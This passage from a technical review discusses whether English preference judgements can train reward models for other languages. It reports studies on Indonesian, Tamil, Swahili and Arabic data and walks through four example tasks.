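The researchers trained one reward model on the multilingual pairs and another on the English pairs, then tested both in English. The multilingual model was more accurate on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%) but less accurate on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%). Its advantage on RM-Bench came from being less influenced by answer length. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Native judgements improved this aspect of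 English scoring, but the study did not test whether they improved answers in Korean or Polish.

*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) contains 522 prompts from native Indonesian speakers, some original and others based on teaching materials, articles and websites. Two groups of native annotators rated five models' answers for relevance and fluency and chose a favourite, producing 4,099 preference pairs. Agreement between the groups (alpha) was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. The team acknowledges that it used few annotators and that their backgrounds were similar.

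Wiyono and colleagues used these pairs to test existing models but did not train a reward model on them, so the gain from such training is unknown. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B picked the preferred answer 71.7% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 74.3% of the time. A reward model trained on Indonesian judgements could therefore do better than existing ones, though some of the errors may be close calls between similar answers.

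### How much local data does a mix need?

The clearest experiment on proportions comes from Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They trained models to choose among fixed options, such as whether a message is toxic, using 24,000 examples. They then replaced some of the English examples with examples in another language. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy remained below English:

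| Local examples out of 24,000 | Qwen3.8, Tamil | Qwen3.8, Swahili | Gemma 4, Tamil | Gemma 4, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 8,000 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

For Qwen, the first 2,000 Tamil examples narrowed the gap by 5.7 points, and another 6,000 narrowed it by only 2.0 more. For Gemma, local data made no clear difference. Choosing Gemma as the base model improved Tamil results more than training Qwen on 8,000 Tamil examples did.

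The effect of English training examples on Tamil accuracy depended on the task. After training on English mathematics, Qwen's accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, although this training included no Tamil mathematics. Training on English examples of judging whether a document is relevant to a query cut Tamil accuracy from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English accuracy hardly changed. English toxicity examples did not improve results in either language, so they can't show whether that skill transfers.

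A developer who checks for such damage should use human translations. In all 23 comparisons that Du and colleagues made, models scored higher on tests translated by a language model than on tests translated by humans. In Tamil reading comprehension, the gap to English was 15.3 points with a human translation and 6.2 with a machine translation.

All these examples have fixed labels, so 2,000 is not a reliable target for judgements about manners. For preference pairs, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, tried to reduce the number needed to 100. They train on several languages in order to find a starting point from which a model can learn another language quickly. If $\mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau)$ is the error of a model with parameters $\omega$ on preferences in language $\tau$, ordinary multilingual training minimises its average. Their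 method minimises the error that remains after one practice step of size $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}(\omega - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau);\,\tau)\big]$$

With 100 pairs in the new language, this improved win rates by up to 33.4% over standard training in tests of general instructions. A hundred pairs could hardly cover a country's customs, however efficiently a model learns from them.

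Combining data from different sources improved results in two experiments, though not with every training method. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on equal numbers of local-language pairs about local culture, foreign cultures, or an even mix of the two. The mix gave the best scores on local culture. Liang and colleagues combined ArabPref with CARE. Using direct preference optimisation, Llama's score for cultural appropriateness in Arabic, out of 5, rose from 3.13 to 3.24 with CARE, 3.49 with ArabPref and 3.76 with both. With another training method, adding CARE to ArabPref lowered the score from 3.50 to 3.37.

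The order of training also matters. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning, found that a model lost some of its English ability when it was trained on English first and ten other languages afterwards. Training on all the languages together avoided most of this loss.

None of these experiments varied the proportion of English to local human judgements on the same cultural questions. Current practice does not settle the question either. For a Hebrew model, *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) sampled 150,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them to make a half-English, half-Hebrew mix, so even the Hebrew half contains English judgements.

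### Four cases

The evidence supports different choices for different tasks. These invented examples show what a judgement might depend on:

| Task | Difference between the two answers | Use the English judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that √2 is irrational | One omits a necessary assumption | Yes |
| Summarise a news report | One adds a cause that the report does not mention | After a local check |
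| Write a condolence message | One offers a religious blessing, the other celebrates a life | No |
| Advise on a family dispute | One recommends deferring to a parent, the other setting limits | No, except on shared matters such as safety, after a local check |

The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that it equals a fraction in lowest terms, then shows that the top and bottom are both even, which is a contradiction. A proof that omits "in lowest terms" reaches no contradiction in any language. The Tamil mathematics result supports reusing English data here, and so does *GRPO Beyond English*, in which reasoning gains carried over between languages. Models in that study generally improved more when training rewarded them for reasoning in English, even on languages they had trained in. Native speakers should still check that the finished proof reads clearly. Because preference labels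 can reward style, a developer should also verify correctness directly wherever possible.

Wu and colleagues found that reward models from other languages could help with summaries, and that the English one did especially well. The evidence is weaker on whether English labels match local readers' choices. Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the preferred Indonesian summary 68.5% of the time. A developer could check the labels by having local raters judge 200 translated English pairs. If the raters agree with each other on 70% of the pairs and with the English labels on 68%, the labels are about as useful as another local rater's opinion. If they agree with the English labels on only 55%, the developer should collect new ones. With 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points. The raters should also mark unfamiliar names, because a summary that is complete for a German reader may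 need an explanation for an Indonesian one.

The right condolence message depends on the family's customs. An English-speaking rater who doesn't know the family's religion might prefer a secular message, while a devout Muslim family may expect a prayer for the dead. None of the experiments tested condolences directly, but general reward models did worse than random choice on one test of realistic cultural situations. Correcting each language's scores would not change which message ranks first.

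Local raters need to know the family's country and religion as well as Arabic. Liang and colleagues found that guidance on alcohol ranges from prohibition in Saudi Arabia to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon, which has large Christian and Muslim communities. Several hundred judgements may be a sensible start for each setting, but that number is a guess based on CARE's 640 Arabic pairs.

Local judgements about a family dispute can mislead as much as English ones if they select only one answer as best. The Community Alignment survey found similar average preferences in five countries but wide disagreement within each. CARE left out controversial questions, and ArabPref marks one behaviour per situation as preferred, so neither shows how to handle such disagreement. When several local raters disagree over answers that reflect different values, the model should learn to ask about the family or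 offer both approaches.

English judgements can still help with parts of the advice that don't depend on those values. An answer that overlooks a threat of violence is worse in any language, but local experts must check any emergency number, legal protection or shelter that an answer recommends.
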